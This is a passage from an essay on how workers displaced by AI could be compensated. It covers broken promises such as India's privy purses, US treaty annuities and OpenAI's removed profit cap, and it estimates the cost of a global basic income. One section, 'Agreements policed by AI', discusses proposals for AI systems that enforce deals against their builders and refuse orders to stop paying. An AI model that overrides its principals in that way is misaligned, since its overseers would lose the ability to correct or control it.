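Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014), in *The Political Coase Theorem*, tested Acemoglu's theory on 160 students at an Argentine university. A computer paired the students anonymously. One student in each pair had the power to tax, and the other chose how hard to work. Full effort earned the pair 2.5 points in total, worth about $5 each. The taxer could promise a particular tax, and the worker could promise to pay the taxer for giving up the power to tax. The instructions never mentioned politics, and each student played four rounds for money after two for practice. The researchers varied only how likely the promises were to bind.

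| Which promises bind | Predicted total | Actual average total | Taxers who gave up power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.51 | 10% |
| The tax promise, with a 25% chance | 1.88 | 1.53 | 4% |
| The tax promise, with a 75% chance | 2.50 | 1.96 | 3% |
| The payment for giving up power, always | 2.50 | 2.01 | 51% |

A one-in-four chance of enforcement was hardly better than none, while a three-in-four chance raised the total by about 30 percent. If that holds outside the laboratory, a weak guarantee may be worth very little to displaced workers. Even when payment was certain, nearly half the taxers kept their power.

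The students were also kinder than the theory predicts. Without binding promises, the taxer still gave up power in eight of 80 cases. A selfish partner would then have paid nothing, but these taxers received 0.59 points on average, about a quarter of the total. Taxers who kept their power earned more (0.98 points), though with so few cases the difference could be chance. Taxers who gave up power for a guaranteed payment got 1.19.

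A quarter is far more than the 1 percent in the drivers' example. But the students shared a few dollars with a fellow student for about an hour, while the owners of AI would have to share fortunes with millions of strangers for decades.

### Winners who can't pay in advance

The drivers would have no problem if the winners could pay all $30 million at the start. *Power and Inefficient Institutions* (Busch and Muthoo, 2025) examines what happens when winners are too poor to do this and can't borrow enough. Its example is land reform in Indian villages where a landlord is also the main employer and lender. Small farms tend to be more productive than large ones, so dividing the land would raise total output. But villagers with their own land could bargain harder with the landlord over wages and loans.

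Suppose the landlord now gets 140 of the village's total income of 150. Reform would raise the total to 160, with 100 coming from the land and 60 from the villagers' work and borrowing. Once independent, the villagers would keep half of that 60. Even if the landlord kept the other half and everything from the land, he would get 130, so he refuses. The villagers would promise him 145, but they have no savings to pay him in advance, and he couldn't hold them to a promise once he had given up the land. If reform raised the income from the land to 120, he could get up to 150 and might agree.

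In this model, larger gains make a deal more likely even without goodwill, because there is more to hand over when the two sides settle. Very unequal bargaining power makes a deal less likely, because the stronger side has so much to lose.

Few workers facing AI have as much bargaining power as the landlord. American dockworkers come closer than most. In 2025 they ratified a six-year contract with a 62 percent pay rise and limits on automation at East and Gulf Coast ports. Most workers can't stop their employer from installing software, so if they fail to get a deal, the employer can go ahead without compensating them.

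### The Indian princes' guaranteed payments

When British rule in India ended in 1947, 562 princely states covered 48 percent of the country's area, according to Vollmer. The new government wanted to absorb them, so Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister who negotiated with the princes, offered each prince a yearly payment called a privy purse in exchange for his state.

Patel explained the formula for the purses in India's *Constituent Assembly Debates*. A prince would get 15 percent of the first 100,000 rupees of his state's yearly revenue, 10 percent of the next 400,000 and 7.5 percent of the rest, with the purse normally capped at 1 million rupees. A state with revenue of 2 million rupees entitled its prince to 167,500. The purses together cost about 45 million rupees a year, whereas the states had been spending more than 200 million on their rulers.

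The constitution guaranteed the rulers' privy purses. *Privy purse sums of Rulers* (1950) required the central government to pay them directly from its main fund, free of income tax. Patel told the assembly that failing to pay would be a breach of faith.

The Indian government paid the former princely rulers for about twenty years. The Indian Panorama's *Who betrayed Sardar Patel?* lists annual payments from 4.3 million rupees for the Nizam of Hyderabad to 192 rupees for the ruler of Katodia. By 1970 the total had fallen to 40 million rupees a year, about 0.01 percent of India's national income.

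Prime Minister Indira Gandhi set out to abolish the purses anyway. Geographic Insights suggests that she was reacting partly to princes who had joined an opposition party, which beat several of her party's candidates in the 1967 election. Ankit (2022), in *‘The Indian Maharaja under check…’*, also describes pressure inside her party and mass politics outside it. In September 1970 a constitutional amendment to end the payments fell less than one vote short of two-thirds in the upper house. The president then cut off the princes' money at once by ceasing to recognise them as rulers, in the ruler of Gwalior's case with a one-sentence order, which CaseMine reproduces.

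The Supreme Court struck down these orders that December. According to the Parliament of India's debate record (1970), some members shouted "Shame, shame!" when the news arrived. Gandhi called an early election, won a large majority and tried again. The Parliament of India's *Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Act, 1971* (1971) deleted the guarantee and abolished the purses "notwithstanding anything in this Constitution". The princes later argued before the Supreme Court of India (1993) that the guarantee was part of the constitution's basic structure, which parliament may not change, but they lost.

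The princes lost their purses even though they had a signed agreement, a constitutional guarantee and a court victory, and the payments cost the country almost nothing. This suggests that support for displaced workers may not be safe even once growth has made it cheap. But the princes were few and mostly unpopular, and displaced workers would have far more votes.

The promise was also worth a good deal while it lasted. At 5 percent interest, 22 years of fixed payments are worth about two-thirds as much as the same payments forever. Payments for 22 years would be enough for a driver displaced at 55, but one displaced at 25 would lose her income at 47.

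### Treaty payments to Native nations

The United States acquired much of its land through treaties with Native nations, and often paid for it in annuities, fixed yearly amounts of money or goods. *Indian Annuities* describes how these payments made Native people more dependent on the government for survival. Some treaties allowed officials to withhold a person's share for drinking alcohol.

The president and the Senate made the treaties, but the House of Representatives also had to approve the money. *Indian Appropriations Act 1871* reports that House members resented having so little say and at times refused to fund new treaties. By then, many politicians and journalists no longer saw any reason to negotiate. The Oregon History Project's *News Editorial, Indian Treaties* reproduces an 1867 newspaper article urging the country to "assert its superiority" instead.

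In 1871 the House added a clause to a routine spending bill, ending treaty-making with Native American tribes. American Indian magazine's *1871* reports that Congress agreed to honour about 368 existing treaties. According to the National Library of Medicine's *1871*, Congress had left unratified nearly half of the treaties the government had negotiated.

Even a ratified treaty gave little protection. In the summer of 1862, the yearly payment to the Dakota in Minnesota came late, when many of them were short of food, and some went to war. Congress responded by cancelling the Dakota's treaties and annuities. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Lakota "absolute and undisturbed use" of the Black Hills and required three-quarters of their adult men to approve any sale. After an army expedition found gold there in 1874, Congress refused to fund more food for the Lakota until they gave up the hills.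 Only about a tenth of the men signed, and Congress took the land anyway.

In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld compensation of more than $100 million for the Black Hills, but the Lakota and other Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back. Congress still decides every year how much to spend on most Native schools, hospitals and policing. *The gov't has underfunded its Native obligations for decades* (2025), a Daily Kos opinion piece by a writer of Native heritage, criticizes this practice.

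Like the treaty nations, displaced workers on a government benefit would have given up their means of earning a living and would depend on yearly payments from a legislature that no longer needed anything from them. But they could vote for that legislature, which most Native people could not do in the nineteenth century.

### OpenAI's profit cap

A company can break a promise too. OpenAI began as a non-profit and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. It capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. In a post quoted by the newsletter Obsolete, the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that if OpenAI created as much value as it hoped, "all but a fraction is returned to the world".

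OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got 26 percent of the company's shares, worth about $130 billion. It will receive more shares if the company's value grows more than tenfold within 15 years. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* notes that OpenAI didn't say how many more. Microsoft kept 27 percent, and employees and other investors held about 47 percent.

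The foundation may be better off under the new terms if OpenAI is only moderately successful, since the cap would have paid out only after investors had become enormously rich. But displaced workers would need the money most if investors did become that rich. Obsolete works through an estimate in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. The cap would have given the non-profit the vast majority of this, while a 26 percent stake would be worth about $8 trillion, plus whatever the extra shares added.

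Sam Altman said the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AI, but not now that there were many strong competitors. Obsolete suspects that investors had begun to see a real chance of reaching the cap. Investors also had leverage, because OpenAI needed their money and could tell California's attorney general that many had refused to invest under the old structure. The public was supposed to benefit from the cap but had no contract to enforce. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have tried to block the change on the public's behalf, but they accepted it with conditions. Six months later, OpenAI proposed its public wealth fund without committing to pay for it.

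### Paying in cash or shares

The safest payment is a buyout that arrives before the group gives anything up. But a full buyout would cost about as much as everything American households own, or more, and people can spend the money too soon, as many samurai did.

Winners who are short of cash can give shares instead, which are a claim on future gains. If the winners in the drivers' example expect to gain $100 million, giving the drivers shares worth another 4 percent of that would close the gap. This gives them a big advantage over the Indian villagers, who could offer the landlord only a promise.

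Shares fail as compensation when their new owners sell them cheaply. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A government can also tax shares heavily once their owners have lost political influence. A right to switch off the machines would deter the government only until companies moved the work elsewhere.

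### Constitutions and automatic triggers

A constitutional guarantee is only as strong as the rules for amending the constitution. In India, one big election victory was enough to remove one. An American amendment also needs the approval of 38 of the 50 states, and the country has adopted only one in the past fifty years. These rules would make a constitutional guaranteed income very hard to repeal, but also very hard to pass. Workers would have to win the amendment while they still had leverage. They would also need to choose its terms carefully, because inflation would erode a sum fixed in dollars and raising it would take another amendment.

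Laws with an automatic trigger, like those Dynan and colleagues suggest, are easier to pass because nobody has to pay anything yet. But legislators can repeal them when payment comes due, or ignore them, as Alaska's legislature has ignored the state's dividend formula.

Somebody also has to decide whether the trigger has been reached. Under an earlier agreement, OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's access to its technology by declaring that it had built AGI. Transformer reports that an independent expert panel must now verify any such declaration, but that it isn't clear what definition the panel will use. A company that had to pay displaced workers once its AI matched humans would have a strong reason to argue that the AI hadn't done so. Official statistics such as labour's share of income would be harder to dispute, though governments revise them.

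### Vetoes and outside enforcement

A veto lets a group keep some leverage instead of exchanging all of it for a promise. Galiani and colleagues give the example of England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Before it, the king had trouble borrowing because nobody could make him repay. Afterwards, Parliament had much more control over spending and the king could no longer dissolve it, so his promises became more believable. Displaced workers could have a similar veto if, for example, a company needed their fund's consent to cut dividends or move its data centres abroad.

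The Lakota's veto over the sale of their land failed because the government could take the land without their consent. A veto can also fail when the people who hold it are too close to the people it should restrain. OpenAI's non-profit has a safety committee that can stop the release of a model, but the non-profit's board is almost identical to the company's. And a veto that works can block changes that would benefit nearly everyone, as the landlord's refusal did.

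Courts can make a company keep a contract with its former workers. A government has no such authority above it, but it could put a fund's assets in another country, where a later legislature couldn't simply seize them. The legislature could still refuse to pay in any more money, and the host country might freeze the assets, as Western governments did with about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022.

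Forethought gives two further reasons why promises about future wealth are hard to enforce. Escrow, in which a third party holds money until both sides have kept their word, doesn't work for wealth that nobody has yet. And courts in most common-law countries generally won't let people sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, so a worker and an investor who agreed today to share their future AI income might be unable to enforce the deal in court.

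### Agreements policed by AI

AI might eventually enforce promises that no court can. Forethought suggests that two rival governments could each install AI systems that carry out the terms of an agreement, even against the wishes of the government that built them. They could also jointly create an independent armed force controlled by such systems. A more modest version might be an AI system that manages a public fund for displaced workers and refuses any order to stop paying them.

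Each side would have to check that the other's system worked as described and had no hidden instructions. Forethought admits that this could be difficult, and that leaders might find such arrangements too strange or untested to rely on, but is more hopeful than not. Displaced workers would have particular reason to worry, because the people who owed them money would probably build the system and own the computers it ran on. But a system that nobody could overrule would keep enforcing any mistakes in the original agreement.

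### Whether to make deals early

Forethought argues that some deals about wealth from AI are possible only while nobody knows who will win, just as a homeowner can insure her house against lightning only before it strikes. Many people think society should put off permanent agreements until it understands the consequences better, but by then it may be too late to make these deals.

Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive lead in AI. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each tenfold increase in resources matters equally to them, the gamble is worth the same to either country as a guaranteed 100 units. Splitting the total would give them 5,000 each. But once one country's chance of winning rises above about 92 percent, it will prefer the gamble to an even split.

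Workers could make similar deals. Suppose a bus driver and an electrician both expect that in ten years one of them will earn $100,000 and the other $10,000, with even odds on who earns which. By the same reasoning, this gamble is worth about $32,000 to each of them. If they agree now to split their incomes equally, each will get $55,000. Once the driver has lost her job, the electrician has no selfish reason to agree.

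Workers can't insure each other against full displacement because they would all lose their incomes together, so they would need a deal with people who expect to own AI. A founder who doesn't yet know whether her company will succeed might readily agree to give up a tenth of any fortune above $10 billion, since she will probably never have to pay. Investors accepted OpenAI's cap on their returns in 2019 under similar uncertainty. But if the founder's company does succeed, she will have the strongest reason to escape her pledge.

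The main argument against early deals is that people may give away too much before they understand what it is worth. Someone who sold her share of future AI wealth for $5,000 today could never earn it back if her labour had lost its value. Rich and well-connected people are also likely to understand these claims first. Forethought would therefore restrict the deals, for example by testing whether people understand them, cancelling those that were clearly unwise from the start, or stopping anyone from committing more than perhaps 10 percent of their future claims. Forethought thinks allowing some early deals with such limits is much better than allowing none.

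Another safeguard is to make a deal temporary. The countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because they didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But a side that has grown stronger by the time of the review can demand better terms. A displaced driver would have much less to bargain with in 30 years than now, so she would be wise to make her basic income permanent and leave only increases to be negotiated later.

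## Covering people in countries that do not own the AI industry

A bus driver in Nairobi could lose her job to the same software as a driver in Ohio. The driver in Ohio can vote for politicians who promise to tax the company that made the software, and she can claim whatever benefits Congress still provides. The driver in Nairobi can also vote, but her government cannot tax a Californian company's worldwide profits. Abundance, political rights and ownership might make displacement by AI easier to cushion, but mostly in high-income countries, where only about a sixth of the world's people live.

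Sen. Bernie Sanders's proposed fund would pay out about $350 billion a year. That is more than the $304 billion a year that *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) estimates would nearly end extreme poverty worldwide. But the bill would send the fund's dividends to people in the United States.

### Basic income by country group

A basic income at the poverty line is often said to cost 20 to 30 percent of GDP in middle- and high-income countries and 50 percent or more in low-income ones. These figures come from a working paper by the United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO), *Universal Basic Income proposals in light of ILO standards* (Ortiz, Behrendt and colleagues, 2018). The paper estimates the cost of a payment at each country's own poverty line in 130 countries, once with full payments for children and once with half payments.

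| Country group | Cost with full payments for children | Cost with half payments for children |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 30% of GDP | 27% of GDP |
| Upper middle income | 23% | 20% |
| Lower middle income | 28% | 23% |
| Low income | 79% | 62% |

The familiar "50 percent" is closer to their average for sub-Saharan Africa, which is 49 percent with half payments for children. Individual countries range from 3 percent of GDP in Mongolia to more than 100 percent in a few African countries. The cost is higher in rich countries than in middle-income ones because rich countries usually define poverty relative to typical incomes.

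These are gross costs, but no low-income country could collect 62 percent of its GDP for a single programme. The ILO economist Umberto Cattaneo estimates that even basic social protection would require low-income countries to raise four times their governments' current total spending.

Such estimates depend heavily on how generous the benefits are. Development Pathways (2025) criticises another ILO costing for using an old-age pension of $5,559 a year in Sudan but $3,949 in Bulgaria, a much richer country. Smaller benefits would cut the cost proportionally, but a payment well below the poverty line wouldn't serve the purpose of a basic income.

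The same bill looks small relative to the world economy. Ortiz and colleagues put the cost for all low-income countries combined at 0.66 percent of world GDP, or roughly $780 billion at 2025 GDP.

### A floor for everyone in the world

National poverty lines differ, so a world floor needs a common one. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) sets the line for extreme poverty at $3.00 a day in 2021 international dollars, each of which buys what a dollar bought in the United States that year. This line is typical of the poorest countries' national poverty lines, and the World Bank uses higher ones for middle-income countries.

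Paying $3.00 a day to 8.2 billion people would cost about $9 trillion a year. World GDP in 2026 is $222.8 trillion in international dollars, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), or roughly $180 trillion in 2021 prices. The payments would cost about 5 percent of that. If output per person grew by 10 percent a year for ten years, they would cost about 2 percent of world GDP.

| Payment to every person | Share of world GDP now | After ten years at 10% growth |
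|---|---|---|
| $3.00 a day (extreme poverty line) | 5% | 2% |
| $4.20 a day (typical of lower-middle-income countries) | 7% | 3% |
| $8.30 a day (typical of upper-middle-income countries) | 14% | 5% |
| $15,000 a year (the American floor costed earlier) | 60% | 23% |

A world government could afford the first three rows today, but none exists, and the growth from AI may not happen where the recipients live. If AI made rich countries grow by 10 percent a year while a low-income country grew by 2 percent, a basic income that now costs that country 62 percent of GDP would still cost it 51 percent after ten years.

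Paying only poor people would be far cheaper. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* uses household surveys from 34 countries, where 76 percent of the world's extremely poor people live. Governments there don't know most people's incomes, so in the paper's scheme a statistical model sets payments using things an official can check, such as what a house is made of. Some money goes to people who aren't poor, which makes the scheme four times as expensive as it would be with perfect information about incomes. Cutting extreme poverty worldwide to 1 percent would still cost 0.28 percent of world GDP.

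That estimate uses an older poverty line of $2.15 a day in 2017 prices. Bringing people up to the $3.00 line would cost 64 percent more in the 34 countries, and the same increase worldwide would raise the total to about $500 billion a year. The estimate also assumes that people keep their current incomes. Each additional billion people left with no income would add at least $1.1 trillion in international dollars, or 0.6 percent of world GDP, even if officials identified all of them correctly.

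### How a country can lose wages and gain no profits

Nearly two million Filipinos work in call centres and other outsourced office jobs. Suppose an American insurer pays a company in Manila $15,000 a year for one agent's work, then replaces the agent with an American AI service that costs $3,000 a year. The insurer saves $12,000 and the AI company earns $3,000. The Philippines loses $15,000 of export earnings, which had paid the agent, her managers and the landlord. Its government can't tax the insurer or the AI company on their gains.

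Work for local customers can disappear too. If the bus company in Nairobi replaces a driver who earns $3,000 a year with software that costs $2,500, it saves $500 and sends $2,500 to California. Kenya's tax base shrinks from $3,000 of wages to $500 of profit. Low pay gives the driver some protection, since software and sensors costing $10,000 a year would replace a driver in Ohio long before they replaced her. The agent in Manila has less protection, because an AI service that answers phones doesn't need a vehicle.

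Migrants' wages are also at risk. Migrants sent roughly $685 billion home to low- and middle-income countries in 2024, about three times as much as all foreign aid that year. If a Filipino nurse in London or a Nepali builder in Qatar lost their job to AI, their family would lose an income even if no one used AI where the family lives.

A country's GDP could rise while its people got poorer. Growiec and colleagues allow for this by subtracting the income of foreign owners from what residents receive. Suppose a country produces 100, of which workers get 60 and foreign investors get 10, so residents have 90. AI then doubles output to 200, and wages fall to zero. If foreigners own 80 percent of the capital, residents are left with 40. The government would have to tax the foreigners' 160 at 31 percent just to bring residents back to 90, and investors might move their capital elsewhere. It could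 collect even less from an AI service that runs in a data centre in Virginia.

Some countries without leading AI companies are already gaining from AI. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) finds that demand for AI is lifting economies in the technology supply chain. Taiwan makes the chips, and South Korea makes the memory. But most poor countries sell the industry nothing except perhaps minerals, and the history of oil states suggests that mineral income often stays with whoever controls the mine.

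### What rich countries give now

Rich countries already send money abroad as aid, but they are sending less. Aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1 percent after inflation in 2025, the largest yearly drop on record, according to the OECD (2026). It came to $174.3 billion, or 0.26 percent of the donors' national income, down from 0.34 percent in 2024. *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026) cites a projected further fall of 6.9 percent in 2026. RTP's *Ajuda ao Desenvolvimento deve cair este ano 6,9%* (2026) gives a projected fall of 11.6 percent for sub-Saharan Africa.

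All of this aid would pay for about a third of the $500 billion needed to nearly end poverty at the $3.00 line, and it already pays for vaccines, refugees and much else. The 34 countries in the poverty study would need an average of 16 percent of their GDP to reach even the older target. In 2023, before the cuts, they received aid worth 7 percent of GDP.

If donors kept giving 0.26 percent of their income and their economies grew by 10 percent a year, aid would reach about $450 billion in today's money after ten years. Past giving offers little reason to expect that share to hold. In the early 1960s donors gave roughly 0.5 percent of much smaller incomes. Aid grew in dollars over the following decades, but its share of income fell as donors got richer. This is evidence against relying on abundance to make people generous towards foreigners.

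Voters in rich countries say they would give more aid. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* reports a survey from early 2026 in which 73.5 percent of people in nine rich countries supported giving 0.5 percent of GDP to poor countries' governments. Almost as many supported giving it directly to poor people. But survey respondents don't have to pay for the aid they support. Politicians seldom lose elections for cutting aid, and the people who lose most from the cuts can't vote in those elections.

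Private donors might make up part of the difference. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) cites a suggestion that AI fortunes could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy. The lower figure is slightly less than the fall in aid between 2024 and 2025. The donors would also decide how to spend the money.

### Ways to share AI income across borders

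The best-known proposal for AI companies is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2020. A company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they became enormous relative to the world economy, for example 20 percent of any profit above 1 percent of world GDP. A company with annual profits equal to 2 percent of 2025 world GDP, or about $2.4 trillion, would owe roughly $240 billion a year, more than all the aid given in 2025.

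Signing was attractive because it would cost almost nothing while such profits seemed unlikely. No leading AI company is publicly known to have signed. OpenAI's profit cap was based on a similar idea and lasted only until the company's investors had reason to object to it.

Governments could instead collect the money through an international fund. In *The Global Justice Platform*, Bothe, Chancel and colleagues (2026) propose one that would spend up to 8 to 10 percent of world GDP a year between 2030 and 2060 on climate, infrastructure, education and health. This is more than fifty times present aid. A global wealth tax would supply part of the money, but no government has agreed to the plan. In *Chapter 2. How to Get There*, the Global Justice Project calculates that 85 to 95 percent of people in rich countries would end up with higher incomes, but says fierce opposition could still extend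 well beyond the very rich.

A country acting alone can tax what foreign technology companies sell to its residents. France has done this since 2019, at 3 percent, and Britain since 2020, at 2 percent. But the sums are small. A 3 percent tax on the Nairobi bus company's software bill would raise $75 a year, compared with the $3,000 wage the software replaced. The United States also objects to such taxes, and Canada dropped its version in 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

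Public stakes in AI companies have so far been national projects. Sam Altman has offered the US government 5 percent of OpenAI, and if other AI companies did the same, the holdings would be worth around $800 billion, according to The Fulcrum. That is about $2,400 for each American, or less than $100 for each person in the world.

Other governments can buy shares, as Norway and the Gulf states do, but they need money first. If local prices are low enough that the $3.00-a-day floor costs $440 per person a year in actual dollars, a fund that pays out 5 percent a year would need $8,800 per person. That is about eight times the annual income per person below which the World Bank classes a country as low-income.

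### Leicht's advice to middle powers

Richer countries without leading AI companies have better options. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes some in an interview with 80000_Hours (2026), *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*. He wants these countries to hold something the AI industry needs, which would give them the kind of leverage that workers lose when they can no longer strike.

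A country without its own AI industry could quickly build data centres and offer them to American AI companies in exchange for guaranteed access to any model sold in the United States. Leicht recommends signing these deals with the companies rather than the US government, so that the companies have their own reasons to lobby against a cut-off. He also recommends stopping foreign investors from buying factories that make chip equipment, memory or robots. A country that sells a robotics firm for a few billion dollars now could be giving up its share of the AI economy for decades.

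The most ambitious option is for allied democracies to build a leading model of their own. Leicht estimates the cost at $500 billion over four years, rising by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. If Europe, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia all joined, it would cost them roughly 0.4 percent of their combined GDP a year. He doubts it will happen, because finance ministries would have to borrow for a project with no clear customers, and the United States could withhold the chips.

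Leicht prefers to fund support for displaced workers through corporate income tax rather than a tax on tokens, which would discourage companies from using AI. Firms that depend on data centres can't move everything to a tax haven. But he still expects a severe loss of revenue and says he has no clean solution.

This advice suits the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories can't do without. It offers much less to Malawi.

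### Whether cheap AI could help without transfers

Poor countries might not need a share of AI profits if AI makes medicine, teaching and manufactured goods very cheap. Kenyans benefited from mobile money even though they owned only part of the company that provided it. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that the service had lifted 2 percent of Kenyan households out of poverty.

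Early evidence on AI services is encouraging but thin. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported that clinicians with an AI assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors, though patients were not measurably more likely to say they felt better. In another Kenyan experiment, an AI business adviser did not change small firms' average results. Owners who were already doing well gained, while struggling owners did worse.

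Access to AI seems a smaller problem than income. Leicht estimates that freely downloadable models are only about four months behind the best ones. He expects the gap to grow, but a year-old model can still help a nurse. Poor households, however, typically spend around half their money on food. If the driver in Nairobi spends $300 of her $3,000 on medical care and schooling, and AI cuts those costs by 90 percent, she saves $270 a year. That is welcome if she still has her job, but it makes up for very little of her pay if she loses it.

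The longer record is mixed as well. Extreme poverty fell from an estimated 41 percent of the world's people in 1981 to 8 percent in 2024, mostly through economic growth rather than transfers. Much of the fall happened in China, where hundreds of millions of people left farming for better-paid work, often in factories that exported to rich countries. Robots could close that route to countries that haven't yet taken it. According to the World Bank, poverty reduction has already nearly stalled in the 2020s, while phones and solar panels kept getting cheaper.

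Cheap AI would therefore probably help most where people have little paid work to lose. A farmer in Malawi who grows her own food could get better advice on seeds and a quicker diagnosis for a sick child. The call-centre agent in Manila could get the same help, but she would still need someone to replace her lost wages.
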